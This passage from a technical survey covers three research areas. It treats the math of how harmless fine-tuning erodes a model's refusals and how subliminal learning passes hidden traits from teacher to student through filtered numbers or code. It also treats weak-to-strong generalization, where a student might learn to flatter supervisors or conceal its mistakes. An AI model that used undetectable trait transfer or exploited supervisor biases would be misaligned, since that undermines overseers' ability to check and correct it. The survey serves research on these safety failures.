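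Springer and colleagues measure the sensitive directions with the Fisher information matrix, which is built from the gradients of the model's log-probabilities. For small parameter changes, the loss of safety is about half the squared size of the change, weighted by this matrix. They then expand the path of training to second order. If g is the fine-tuning gradient and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss, the parameters after time t have moved by

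−tg + ½t²Hg.

Even if g has no component along the sensitive directions, Hg can have one. Movement along those directions then grows as t², and the damage grows as the square of that movement, t⁴. Doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16, so safety may seem stable for a while and then deteriorate quickly.

Springer and colleagues' mathematics is sound, but it doesn't show that the linear picture fails, because the same thing happens in linear regression. Take a model with two weights, where the second controls refusals and both start at 0. Two harmless training examples have the features (2, 1) and (1, −1), each with target 1. On the first step, their effects on the second weight cancel exactly. The model then fits the first example faster than the second, so the effects stop canceling. The second weight moves by about −1.5t² early in training, where t is training time, and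 ends at −1/3. The kernel never changed, and kernel regression would have given the −1/3 before training began. The argument shows that a protection based only on the first gradient can fail, but not whether a fixed-kernel calculation of the whole run would have predicted the damage.

In this example, a developer could protect refusals completely by removing the second weight's component from every step, though the model would then fit the task less well. In a real network, the sensitive directions may rotate during training, and Springer and colleagues note that the protection would have to follow them. One alternative is to train the linearized model itself, in which the gradients are constant. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues, 2026) does this with image models. In a linearized model, the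 effect of an update on another task's outputs follows exactly from the gradients, so the researchers can penalize that effect without having the other task's data. They approximate the penalty to make it practical to compute. They wanted to combine separately trained skills, but the same penalty could in principle protect refusals too.

Springer and colleagues call the loss of safety "structurally inevitable", but their theorem applies only when three conditions hold. One is that Hg has a sizable component along the sensitive directions, which they did not measure because it would take too much compute. The law also covers only early training and assumes that the model starts out perfectly trained for safety, though they say a weaker assumption would be enough.

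Their experiments test the simpler question of whether the damage from fine-tuning is related to how much the change in the weights overlaps with the sensitive directions. They fine-tuned two language models, with 1.7 and 3 billion parameters, on seven datasets, calculated the overlap for each change, and scored the models' replies to 520 harmful requests. With full fine-tuning, the overlap mostly separated the datasets that did more damage from those that did less. One exception was a set of ordinary instructions that earlier researchers had selected for its harmful effect. With LoRA, the overlap had no clear relationship to the damage.

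Since the overlap uses the change in the weights, it can be computed only after fine-tuning, though before any safety testing. Two of the datasets that Springer and colleagues call seemingly benign consist of bad medical and risky financial advice, so the score may partly reflect the difference between harmful and harmless data. Training on bad advice can also change a model's persona, which overlap alone doesn't explain.

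*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) gives better evidence that the kernel itself changes. In its experiments, fine-tuning on harmless data made the Fisher matrix sharper in certain late parts of the network. The model still represented safety internally, but that representation was no longer linked to refusals. The Fisher matrix and the kernel are built from the same kind of gradients, so a large change in one normally means a change in the other. The paper also concludes that training examples whose gradients conflict with safety are enough to cause the damage, but that the damage can also occur without them. A developer who used the kernel only to screen out such examples would therefore miss some of the data that causes the damage.

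### Small steps and long runs

The difference between one step and a whole run matters most for reinforcement learning. Tomihari treats the higher-order terms as negligible because developers use small learning rates and limit the size of the gradients. That justifies applying the formula at each step with the current kernel, but not forecasting the end of a long run from the kernel at the start, which he doesn't attempt.

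Random sampling of replies adds to the difficulty, as Feng and colleagues found when copies of one half-trained model diverged. Tomihari's result may explain why. Rewarding a reply makes similar replies more likely, so early chance differences could grow.

Higher learning rates can also make fine-tuning nonlinear. On a task of sorting news articles by topic, Malladi and colleagues found that the kernel matched the accuracy of fine-tuning, but training with Adam, the most common optimizer for language models, was not linear. They suggest that a very small learning rate would have solved the task, but the rate that gave the best accuracy was larger and made training more complicated. Adam also causes a problem in long runs because each step depends on all the earlier gradients. Malladi and colleagues derived a kernel for early training, when Adam roughly follows the sign of each gradient. They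 also cite a proof by Littwin and Yang that no kernel can describe Adam with large batches in general, including late in training. The bound from Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also weakens over time, growing in proportion to the length of training even under a strong penalty.

The linear approximation is therefore best supported for short supervised fine-tuning, with a modest learning rate, on something the model can nearly do already. Li and colleagues' training on admitting factual errors might qualify, since a chatbot can usually say whether an answer was right. The evidence for the approximation comes mostly from small models classifying text, where the kernel's accuracy matches that of fine-tuning. A kernel could match the accuracy and still mispredict how the model responds to the unusual prompts that reveal a disposition. For long reinforcement learning, the formula can help explain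 individual steps, but we have little reason to trust a forecast made from the pretrained kernel.

A theorem about a single small step avoids most of these problems, because it depends on the gradients only at the starting point. One such theorem concerns subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a trait from data that seem unrelated to it.

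## How traits pass from teacher to student through unrelated data

Companies often train one language model, the student, on text that another model, the teacher, wrote. Alex Cloud and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subliminal Learning* that a student can pick up its teacher's fondness for owls from lists of numbers. To explain this, they proved a theorem based on the same first-order approximation as the one-step formula. Most of the theory described so far concerns loss or accuracy, but this theorem seems to be about how a disposition spreads.

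### Preferences in lists of numbers

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, follow the original procedure closely. They use a system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of a conversation, to tell the teacher that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time. The teacher then continues lists of random three-digit numbers. The researchers discard any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators, and collect 10,000 that pass. The student is the same model without the system prompt. The researchers train it on the lists, then ask about its favorite animal in 50 different ways.

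*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) also describes a control in the original experiments, a second student trained on data from a teacher without the trait. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) ran both the experiment and the control on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The model answered "cat" 3.1 percent of the time before training, 2.9 percent after training on the control teacher's numbers, and 91.1 percent after training on the cat-loving teacher's numbers. The increase therefore came from something in the cat-loving teacher's numbers rather than from training on numbers in general.

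Whatever carries the trait is hard to detect in the data. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues asked other language models to judge the data and also tried putting it into a prompt, but neither method revealed the trait. The trait also passes to the student when the data is computer code or written reasoning instead of numbers.

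It is less clear that the student's preference is stable enough to count as a disposition. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, using a system prompt that called the model ChatGPT. The student named wolves in 97.9 percent of its responses when tested with the same prompt, but in 0.9 percent when the prompt called it Qwen. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) also points out that the teachers in these studies always like the animal in question, so the tests can't distinguish a student that has learned to prefer owls from one that has only learned to mention them.

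### Digits learned from noise

Cloud and colleagues also built a much simpler version with image classifiers. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) repeated it with 100 random seeds. The network has ten outputs, one for each digit, and three extra outputs that don't stand for anything. The teacher learns to classify handwritten digits using only the first ten. The student starts from the same random weights and learns only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. Although it never trains on a digit or a label, the student classified 55 percent of test digits correctly on average, compared with about 10 percent for guessing. Individual runs ranged from 26 to 76 percent.

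In a similar experiment with a smaller network, Li, Ying and colleagues found that the student reached 75.2 percent accuracy when it shared the teacher's starting weights and 9.5 percent when it didn't. When they let only the weights of the extra outputs change, accuracy was no better than without training, but when they let only the earlier layers change, it was 73.1 percent. So the student learns through changes to the layers that the digit outputs and the extra outputs share.

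### Why the student follows the teacher

Let the teacher and student share the starting parameters θ₀, and let D be the small displacement that training has given the teacher. For each input, J is the table of output gradients at θ₀, with one row per output. To first order, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by JD. If the student takes a gradient step on half the squared difference, summed over its training inputs, it moves by

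s = η Σ JᵀJD,

where η is the learning rate. The dot product of this step with the teacher's displacement is

D·s = η Σ |JD|².

This is a sum of squares, so it is never negative for any inputs. It is zero only if the displacement leaves the teacher's outputs unchanged on all of them. For language models, which output probabilities, the sum is weighted but still can't be negative. When the student trains on sampled tokens, as in the number experiments, the result holds on average over the samples.

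If the teacher's displacement D was one small gradient step on some loss, then D points in the direction in which that loss falls fastest. A student step that agrees with D therefore can't raise the loss, to first order. In the digit experiment, the loss measures how badly the network classifies digits, so matching the teacher's meaningless outputs on noise should make the student a slightly better classifier.

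Li, Ying and colleagues derive the same guarantee from kernels. Training the teacher on a digit changes its extra outputs on noise through a kernel between the two inputs, and training the student on the noise changes its digit outputs through the same kernel in reverse. Multiplying the two gives the square. Their version also implies that having very few extra outputs should create a bottleneck. When they increased the number of extra outputs from one, accuracy rose steeply and then leveled off somewhere between five and ten outputs.

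### A student that moves the wrong way

A model with two parameters shows that the guarantee is weaker than it may appear. Let the teacher's parameters change by D = (1, 2), and let the student train on one input where the gradient of the output is J = (2, 1). The teacher's output on that input has changed by JD = 4, so the student moves along JᵀJD = (8, 4). The dot product with D is 16, the square of 4, as the theorem requires. Yet the student moves mostly in the first parameter, while the teacher changed mostly in the second.

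Suppose the model's score for admitting mistakes is its second parameter minus its first, so the trait's direction is (−1, 1). The teacher's score has risen by 1, but the student's score changes by −8 + 4 = −4 times the learning rate. Imitating a teacher that has become more candid therefore makes the student less candid. The one-step formula gives the same answer. The kernel between the training input and the question about mistakes is (2, 1)·(−1, 1) = −1, and the gap between the teacher's output and the student's is 4, so their product is −4, which is again multiplied by the learning rate.

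Longer training on this input doesn't help. The student matches the teacher's output perfectly once it reaches (1.6, 0.8), and its score for candor is then 0.8 below where it began. Adding a second training input with J = (0, 1) would help, because only D matches the teacher on both inputs. The student's score would fall at first but end up 1 above where it began, like the teacher's. So varied data can produce transfer that the theorem doesn't guarantee, at least in a linear model. Li, Ying and colleagues similarly suggest that random inputs transfer more because they engage more of the network. On Qwen, data from random-number prompts produced a cat preference of 90.8 percent, compared with 63.1 percent for gibberish prompts and 34.3 percent for medical questions. These results fit the suggestion, but the experiment compared preferences, not kernel values.

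*Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) takes the theorem to mean that "any data generated by a trait-carrying teacher will carry the trait". The two-parameter model is a counterexample. But the paper's method for finding an unknown trait doesn't depend on this reading, because it separately assumes that the trait passes to the student consistently across several datasets.

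The theorem limits the teacher's training loss, so it covers a disposition only if that loss measures it. If a developer fine-tunes a teacher to say that it loves owls, a small imitation step can't make such statements less likely overall. But if fine-tuning on customer-service replies makes a teacher less candid as a side effect, we can't tell from the theorem whether its students will be more or less candid.

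The theorem also doesn't establish how large the effect will be or whether it will last. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes the proof as local, meaning that it guarantees the direction of the student's first update, but later updates may stop following the teacher. At each step of training the digit classifier, Kitkana and Arora compared the gradient from imitating the extra outputs with the gradient that would improve digit classification. The two agreed on 78 percent of steps, but only slightly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 no relationship. When they removed the agreeing part from each step, the student imitated the extra outputs as well as before, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10 percent. In this network, a very small tendency that the theorem guarantees only for the first step persisted and accounted for nearly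 all the digit learning.

*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) has a theorem about whole training runs. Under this theorem, the trait increases if the sum of the trait-related parts of every update outweighs everything else that moved the model along the trait's direction. Because these quantities come from the run itself, the theorem can explain why a student acquired a trait but can't predict whether a student will acquire one.

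Most of the number experiments don't meet the theorem's conditions. Their teachers get the trait from a system prompt, which changes what the model writes without changing its parameters. D is therefore zero, and the theorem doesn't explain the preference that appears in the student.

### How much the shared starting point matters

If the student starts from different weights, it has different gradients, J′. Its step toward the teacher then contains J′ᵀJD, whose dot product with D is (J′D)·(JD). This is no longer a square and can have either sign. The theorem thus gives a reason to expect more reliable transfer with a shared initialization, but it doesn't rule out transfer without one.

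The early evidence suggested that a shared initialization was necessary. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between independently initialized models, and neither did Li, Ying and colleagues in their image classifiers. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) then tested this more thoroughly on small open models, mainly versions of Pythia with different random seeds. Tang and colleagues discovered that some of these versions shared their initial weights, so they retrained two models. They counted how many students had a stronger preference than every control student.

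When the teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97 percent of students passed this test, and among those the probability of the target animal typically rose by 35 percentage points. When the models differed in both initial weights and the order of their training data, 19 percent passed, with a typical gain of 0.8 points. That pass rate is far higher than chance would produce, and the transfer also occurred between models of different sizes and architectures. Transfer therefore does not require a shared initialization, though sharing one makes a large difference when the student trains on numbers.

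In a second set of experiments, the student wrote ordinary text and learned to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Pairs built from the same model had no consistent advantage. But this method also gives the student the teacher's probability for the word "bear" at each point, even if the word never appears. In a version that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, removing animal names from the loss greatly reduced the transfer. When a smaller Pythia model taught a larger one, almost no transfer remained. Much of the transfer between different models may therefore come from words openly related to the trait, which is easier to explain than a student picking up a preference for bears from numbers.

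In *Learning Through Noise*, Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) also conclude that the teacher and student don't need closely matched initializations. Tang and colleagues describe the paper's explanation as compatibility between the two models' output layers, in small networks. A new random initialization normally changes the output layer too, which may be why transfer failed in the earlier image classifiers.

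### Steering vectors, noise and related traits

The theorem doesn't explain why students learn some preferences easily and others hardly at all. Cloud and colleagues found the effect in Qwen only for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes. Nief and colleagues found it for more animals by changing the rank, or size, of the small matrices that LoRA trains. Cats transferred best at rank 8 and eagles at rank 64, but dolphins didn't transfer at any rank. In Tang and colleagues' Pythia models, the stage of pretraining also mattered. Teachers from early checkpoints learned their preference almost perfectly, but students from the same checkpoints picked up little of it.

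In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose that when a teacher's trait comes from a system prompt, it passes to students mostly through a steering vector, a direction in the activations like the one that turns refusal on or off. They computed this vector by averaging the change that a prompt such as "You love cats" makes to the teacher's activations. When they removed the vector while the teacher was writing numbers, students learned almost none of the trait. When they added it to a model without the system prompt, students trained on the resulting numbers did pick up the trait. The students' activations shifted in much the same direction during training.

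This account has some connection to the theorem. Adding a fixed vector to a layer is equivalent to changing a set of constants in that layer, so a prompted teacher behaves roughly like one whose parameters have changed. But the student usually trains other weights, so the sum-of-squares argument still doesn't strictly apply.

Blank and colleagues also used steering to predict which traits would transfer. For each of 16 animals, they measured how often the vector made the original model name that animal. This rate had a rank correlation of 0.75 with how often the trained student named it. Steering never worked for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and students didn't learn those preferences either. Steering did work for peacocks, but students learned that preference only with longer training. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) applied steering vectors directly to the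 teacher and found that students acquired the vectors themselves, including some that encoded whole phrases.

Hadley and Gultepe think the link between an animal and its numbers is essentially an accident of the network. On this view, a prompt about cats disturbs the network in arbitrary ways that happen to favor certain numbers. The link could also come from meaning. For example, a teacher prompted to love cats might write more nines because cats have nine lives. To test this, they added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy copy as both teacher and student. If transfer depended on meaning, noise should have weakened it. Instead, the change in preference grew by a factor of 1.9 in Gemma and 1.3 in Llama, two other open models. They suggest treating the teacher as an almost random network, which a student can decode only if it contains the same accidental links.

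Their other main result conflicts with the steering-vector account. When steered teachers wrote the numbers, the students' activations changed as if someone had added the same vector to them. The activations didn't change this way when prompted teachers wrote the numbers, although the students' preferences changed at least as much. Part of the disagreement may come from which vector each study compared students with. Blank and colleagues used the change that the system prompt makes while the model is writing numbers, but Hadley and Gultepe used a vector from asking the model to talk about cats. The two vectors could point in quite different directions. That can't be the whole explanation, because Hadley and Gultepe also tried to learn a steering vector from the prompted teachers' numbers and failed. The studies also used different models.

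In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) found evidence against a purely random link. They gave teachers one of 30 colors, cities or animals to favor, then measured how training on the teacher's data changed the student's probability of giving each of the 30 answers. A teacher that favored emerald could raise the probability of "green" by a larger factor than that of "emerald". In 678 of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the one the teacher favored. The gains tended to go to related answers, such as similar colors or cities in the same region. This held across several models and kinds of data. Hadley and Gultepe's account gives no reason to expect prompts about lions and tigers to lead to similar numbers. But Zhao and Zhong found that traits that changed the numbers in similar ways also tended to transfer to each other. Both views could be partly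 right if related prompts cause similar changes inside the teacher, and the network then turns those changes into numbers in an arbitrary but consistent way.

Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is:

| Question | One finding | A conflicting finding |
|---|---|---|
| Does it occur when all the weights train, without LoRA? | Nief and colleagues: it disappears | Tang and colleagues: it occurs in a small Pythia model |
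| Does it need an optimizer such as Adam? | Blank and colleagues: yes, plain gradient descent fails | Tang and colleagues: no, with a much higher learning rate |
| Does it occur in Llama 3.1? | Nief and colleagues: no | Hadley and Gultepe: yes, with target preferences near 100 percent |
| Can the frequency of each number carry the trait? | Cloud and colleagues: shuffling the numbers across replies removes most of the effect | Tang and colleagues: frequencies alone keep 40 to 92 percent of it in Pythia, but 5 to 36 percent in OLMo |

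Differences in settings probably explain some of these conflicts, especially where a higher learning rate or a longer run revealed an effect that earlier experiments had missed. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, also found the effect fragile. Roughly 5 to 18 percent of the tokens account for most of it, and paraphrasing the prompts mostly suppresses it. A theorem about the sign of one small step can't determine how large any of these effects will be.

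### Grading the theorem

The result belongs in the second grade, as a checkable theorem, but its claim is narrow. Anyone with access to both models can verify that they share a starting point and that the step is small. Under those conditions, the first imitation step cannot raise the teacher's training loss, to first order. The theorem does not cover other traits or a whole training run, though the experiments extend the claim to the whole run for the digit classifier. For preferences in language models, the theorem provides a plausible mechanism and a good reason to prefer teachers and students with different origins, but it does not predict whether a preference will transfer.

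The steering measurements come closer to a tested prediction about a disposition, because researchers can make them before the student trains. Zhao and Zhong steered the untrained student with each teacher's vector and compared the effect on every answer with the effect of later training. When students trained on two-digit numbers, the correlation was 0.80 for colors but only 0.35 for trees. Tang and colleagues, however, found that steering had no detectable predictive value once they accounted for the strength of the teacher's preference, which is easier to measure. Neither the steering effect nor the strength of the teacher's preference follows from the theorem.

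The one-step formula would give a forecast that does come from the theory. It needs only the kernel between the number lists and the question about animals, and the gap between the teacher's outputs and the student's. A system prompt can also cause that gap, so the formula covers prompted teachers too. In a similar test, Hadley and Gultepe averaged the original model's gradients on a steered teacher's numbers before any training, and found that the average correlated with the steering vector. It is not yet known whether the gradients would also reveal a trait that came from a prompt, or whether they would predict how strongly the student will express it.

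## When a strong model trained by a weak one improves on its teacher

In subliminal learning, a student learns something from its teacher that nobody meant to teach. People who expect to train AI systems more capable than themselves hope instead for a student that doesn't learn its teacher's faults. Post-training today depends on people judging whether a model's replies are good. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a future model that writes a million lines of complicated code. Reviewers couldn't reliably tell whether the code was safe, or whether the model answered questions about it honestly. Some of their judgments would be wrong, and a model trained on them might learn the same errors.

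### Small supervisors and large students

Burns and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, had no superhuman model to study, so they put a small language model in the place of the human supervisor. They fine-tuned it on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a larger model on those labels alone. Another copy of the larger model, fine-tuned on correct labels, gave a ceiling for what the student could achieve. Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered,

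PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

If the supervisor scores 60, the student scores 70 and the ceiling is 80, the PGR is 0.5. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group that ran its own experiments with this measure, notes that a student that perfectly imitates its supervisor, including its flaws, gets a PGR of 0.

The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computation as pretraining the smallest. On 22 language classification datasets, GPT-4 trained by a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half the gap. Burns and colleagues then added a loss term that made the student more confident in its own answers, even where they contradicted the supervisor's labels, and this raised the recovery to nearly 80 percent. Results on chess puzzles were mixed.

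Of the three tasks, reward modeling has the most to do with a chatbot's values, and the results on it were poor. A reward model predicts which of two replies people will prefer, and its scores serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. Students usually recovered only about 10 percent of the gap and almost never more than 20 percent. Extra training on the text of the replies, without the preference labels, raised the share recovered by 10 to 20 percentage points.

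The students were trained only to imitate their supervisors, so it's puzzling that they improved on them at all. With unlimited data, a flexible enough student should end up copying its supervisor exactly. Burns and colleagues saw signs of this on the reward modeling task. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. Stopping training at peak accuracy would have added about 5 points of PGR on that task and 15 on the language tasks, but finding the peak requires correct labels, which a real supervisor of superhuman models wouldn't have.

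EleutherAI also reports many cases in which the student performs better than its supervisor but below the ceiling. Some later experiments test situations unlike those in training, where dispositions matter most. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) repeats the reward modeling setup in several domains and then changes the kind of preference. The concern, as its title suggests, is that a student can beat its supervisor on familiar preferences and lose that advantage on unfamiliar ones. A PGR measured on the training distribution would not reveal this loss.

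### How stopping early filters out mistakes

The effect doesn't require a large pretrained model. Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, produced it with two random-feature models that differ only in size. The teacher has few hidden units and learns from correct labels, while the student has far more and learns only from the teacher's output.

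The teacher has too few random features to represent the target exactly, so it makes small errors, which are spread over many modes of the student's kernel. As in the calculation of scaling laws, the student learns strong modes before weak ones. If the target consists of strong modes, the student learns it early, along with the small share of the teacher's errors that lies in those modes. The rest of the errors lie in weak modes, and the student doesn't learn them if training stops early enough.

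For example, suppose the teacher's squared error of 0.30 is spread evenly over 100 directions, with 0.003 in each. A student that learns only the ten leading directions copies 10 × 0.003 = 0.03, a tenth of the teacher's error. But if all the error lies in one of those ten directions, the student copies all of it.

The table shows how the student's squared error depends on the stopping time when the ten leading directions have eigenvalue 1 and the other ninety have eigenvalue 0.01. The target has a squared size of 1 and lies entirely in the leading ten directions. The student's squared error is averaged over the teacher's errors, which are equally likely to be positive or negative. Time is defined as before.

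| Training time | Teacher's error spread over 100 directions | Teacher's error in one leading direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| 500 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

At time 1 the student hasn't learned the target. At time 5 it has, and in the first column it is ten times as accurate as its teacher. By time 500 it has also copied the teacher's mistake. In the second column, no stopping time helps much, because the student learns the mistake exactly as fast as the target.

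The mistakes in the second column follow a pattern that the student can easily learn, while those in the first do not. A reviewer who occasionally misses a bug because she is tired makes mistakes of the first kind. If she trusts any code that comes with a confident explanation, her mistakes belong in the second column, because a language model can easily detect what they have in common.

### How large the gain can be

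Medvedev and colleagues give rates for this gain. They assume that the teacher has unlimited correct data, so its only weakness is its size, and that the student is extremely wide and stops training at the right time. For networks of ReLUs, hidden units that output zero for negative inputs, the student's error is at most about the teacher's raised to the power 1.49. For linear units the power is 2. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, a teacher with an error of 0.01 can have a student with an error of 0.001 with ReLUs and 0.0001 with linear units.

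They also prove that if the target has an average square of 1 and the teacher's error is L, the student's error is at least ¾L². A weaker bound has a short proof. The teacher's output is the closest the teacher can get to the target, so by Pythagoras's theorem its average square is 1 − L. A student that starts from zero and learns each mode only in part can shrink this output but not enlarge it. The student's output therefore falls short of the target by at least 1 − √(1 − L), which is more than L/2, so its squared error is more than L²/4.

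The same reasoning applies to a chain of students in which each one teaches the next, since each student can only shrink the output further. Burns and colleagues tried such chains, which they call bootstrapping, and found that they helped on chess but not on reward modeling. However, the limit doesn't apply when the student's output layer was pretrained, as in most language models, because that layer doesn't start from zero.

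*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) shows that the student's error can also scale as the square of the teacher's in ReLU networks. The inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, and the target is a function of a single degree (linear, quadratic and so on). With a quadratic target and a teacher of d³ hidden units, the teacher's error shrinks like 1/d and the student's like 1/d². The result assumes, without proof, that the random features behave like Gaussian ones, though simulations in up to 28 dimensions agreed closely with the formulas.

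Targets with several components are harder. In one of Oliveira and Paquette's examples, the student takes so long to learn a small component that it has already begun to copy the teacher's mistakes on the main one, so the best possible power is 5/3. In another, the small component is too complex for the teacher to represent, so the student cannot recover it, and no stopping time improves the error by more than a constant factor.

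In both of these papers the teacher does as well as its size allows. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies teachers that learn from limited, noisy data with a penalty on large weights. If the teacher is well tuned, the student's error can't fall with a better exponent than the teacher's as the teacher's data grow. If the teacher's penalty is too small, so that it has fitted the noise, a student with the right settings can always do better. For one choice of target and kernel, the best exponent is 2/3, so ten times as much data divides the student's error by 4.6, even when the teacher's error doesn't fall at all.

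Some of this improvement has little to do with the student being strong. When the student has unlimited examples labeled by the teacher, it can improve the exponent only if it has fewer features than the teacher, because it is then too small to copy the noise. This is nearly the opposite of what Burns and colleagues had in mind. In other settings the student must be wider than the teacher, and the gain would occur even if the teacher's labels were free of noise. Wu and colleagues' formulas closely matched results on artificial data and handwritten digits, but the models tested were still random-feature models.

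### Filtering mistakes or drawing out knowledge

A random-feature student gets all its information about the task from its teacher's labels. Burns and colleagues had a different explanation for language models. They suggested that a model that can write complicated code probably also represents whether the code does what the user asked, so weak labels only have to draw out information the model already has.

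One of their experiments supports this. On some of the language tasks, linear probing (training only a new output layer) with correct labels gave an average accuracy of 72 percent. When they first fine-tuned the whole model on a weak supervisor's labels and then probed it with correct ones, accuracy rose to 78 percent. Fine-tuning on correct labels throughout gave 82 percent. So training on flawed labels made the right answer easier to read from the model's features. A random-feature model can't reproduce this because its features are fixed.

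Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyze a solvable nonlinear model in which the student learns easy features from its teacher and uses its broader pretraining to learn hard ones that the teacher can't capture. So the limit Oliveira and Paquette describe need not hold for a pretrained student. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, study small image networks in which the student's features also change during training. *A statistical framework for weak-to-strong generalization* treats the problem as the transfer of a hidden concept and proves that weak supervision can draw out knowledge from a pretrained language model.

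The distinction matters for values. Filtering requires only that the supervisor's mistakes be hard to learn, whatever the student believed beforehand. Drawing out knowledge works only if the student already represents the right answer and tends toward it once training begins. Most pretrained models probably represent both what an honest reply looks like and what a flattering one looks like, and a weak supervisor may draw out either. The confidence term has a similar weakness because it strengthens whatever the student already leans toward. This helps on a science question that the student understands better than its supervisor, but it could do harm if the student leans toward concealing its mistakes.

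### Forecasting the gain

For a particular teacher and student, a developer would like to know the size of the gain without having correct labels. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, relate it to how much the student disagrees with its teacher after training. For squared error, if the student finds the closest match to the teacher's labels among the functions it can represent, then

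student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement.

This holds if those functions include the target and every mixture of any two of them. In the example with 100 directions, a student that can represent only the leading ten disagrees with its teacher by 0.27, so its error is the teacher's 0.30 minus 0.27, or 0.03. If the teacher's error lies entirely in a leading direction, the disagreement is zero, so the student does not improve on the teacher.

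The formula is useful because researchers can measure disagreement without knowing the right answers. But they have to assume that the student could represent the target. A student with no good representation of candor would also disagree with a candid supervisor, and researchers using the formula would then mistake its failure for an improvement.

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) starts from a related idea, that the gain occurs when the student can't fit the teacher's mistakes without making additional errors. Its bound also covers examples that the teacher left unlabeled because its confidence was too low. The bound depends on conditions on the data distribution and on what the student can represent. Lang et al. show how to check these conditions on a finite sample and present evidence that they hold in practice.

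A 2025 theory by Yihao Xue, Jiping Li and Baharan Mirzasoleiman uses the two models' internal representations, which researchers have measured in language models, to predict how much the student improves on its teacher. According to Wu and colleagues' summary, the student improves when it can represent only a small part of the teacher's mistakes. In the numerical example, that part is 0.03 in one case and 0.30 in the other.

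These results deserve different grades. For language models, the theorems about random features are possibility proofs, since they show that a difference in size is enough to produce the gain, but no language model meets their conditions. The bound from Lang and colleagues is a checkable theorem, and the work of Xue and colleagues is a tested prediction about real language models. All of these results predict accuracy, but none predicts what a student will do when honesty and pleasing the user call for different replies.

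### When the supervisor is biased

All of this theory assumes that a correct target exists and that the teacher's labels are a flawed version of it. That is easy to accept for a question with a known answer, but people may disagree about the target for values, and then nobody can say which of the student's departures from its teacher are improvements. A bias is simpler because the teacher would often recognize it as a mistake if someone pointed it out. It is also systematic by definition, so the second column of the table applies.

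Burns and colleagues give a reason to expect a future model to learn such mistakes easily. Pretraining makes language models very good at predicting what people will say, so a model trained by human supervisors might learn to predict their judgments, mistakes included, rather than give its own best answer. In the theory's terms, pretraining would have made human error a strong direction.

Their own experiments may not show how serious this is. Larger students agreed less with their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones did, but those mistakes came from small language models, which the students had never learned to predict during pretraining. The two results are compatible if small models' mistakes are hard to imitate and people's mistakes are easy to imitate.

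Early stopping can even make a bias worse. An example is the earlier model with two features, the user's tone with strength 2 and the correctness of the answer with strength 1, but with the two now varying independently across the training conversations. The right rule is to admit a mistake only if the answer was wrong. The supervisor almost follows this rule, but it also gives weight to the user's doubts, half as much as to correctness. When a user doubts a right answer, the supervisor's label is ½ − 1 = −½, and the negative sign correctly means that the model should stand by its answer. The sign is also correct in every other case, so the supervisor makes no mistakes if its labels are read only as yes or no.

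The student learns from tone four times as fast as from correctness, because the eigenvalues are the squares of the strengths. At time 0.5 it has learned 86 percent of the tone part of the label and 39 percent of the correctness part. Its output for a doubted right answer is then about 0.43 − 0.39 = 0.04, so it confesses to a mistake it didn't make. It does this until time 0.61. With longer training it matches the supervisor and stands by its right answers. Stopping early removes mistakes in weak directions, but it exaggerates a bias whose direction is stronger than the correct rule's.

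The format of the labels can also enlarge a bias. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), a weak reward model scores two replies, and the strong model's training data marks the higher-scoring one as preferred. Suppose an honest admission deserves a score 0.1 higher than a confident denial, but the weak model adds 0.2 for confidence. By the standard formula for turning scores into preferences, the weak model gives the denial only a 52 percent chance of being the better reply. But the training data marks the denial as preferred in every such pair, so collecting more pairs doesn't correct the error.

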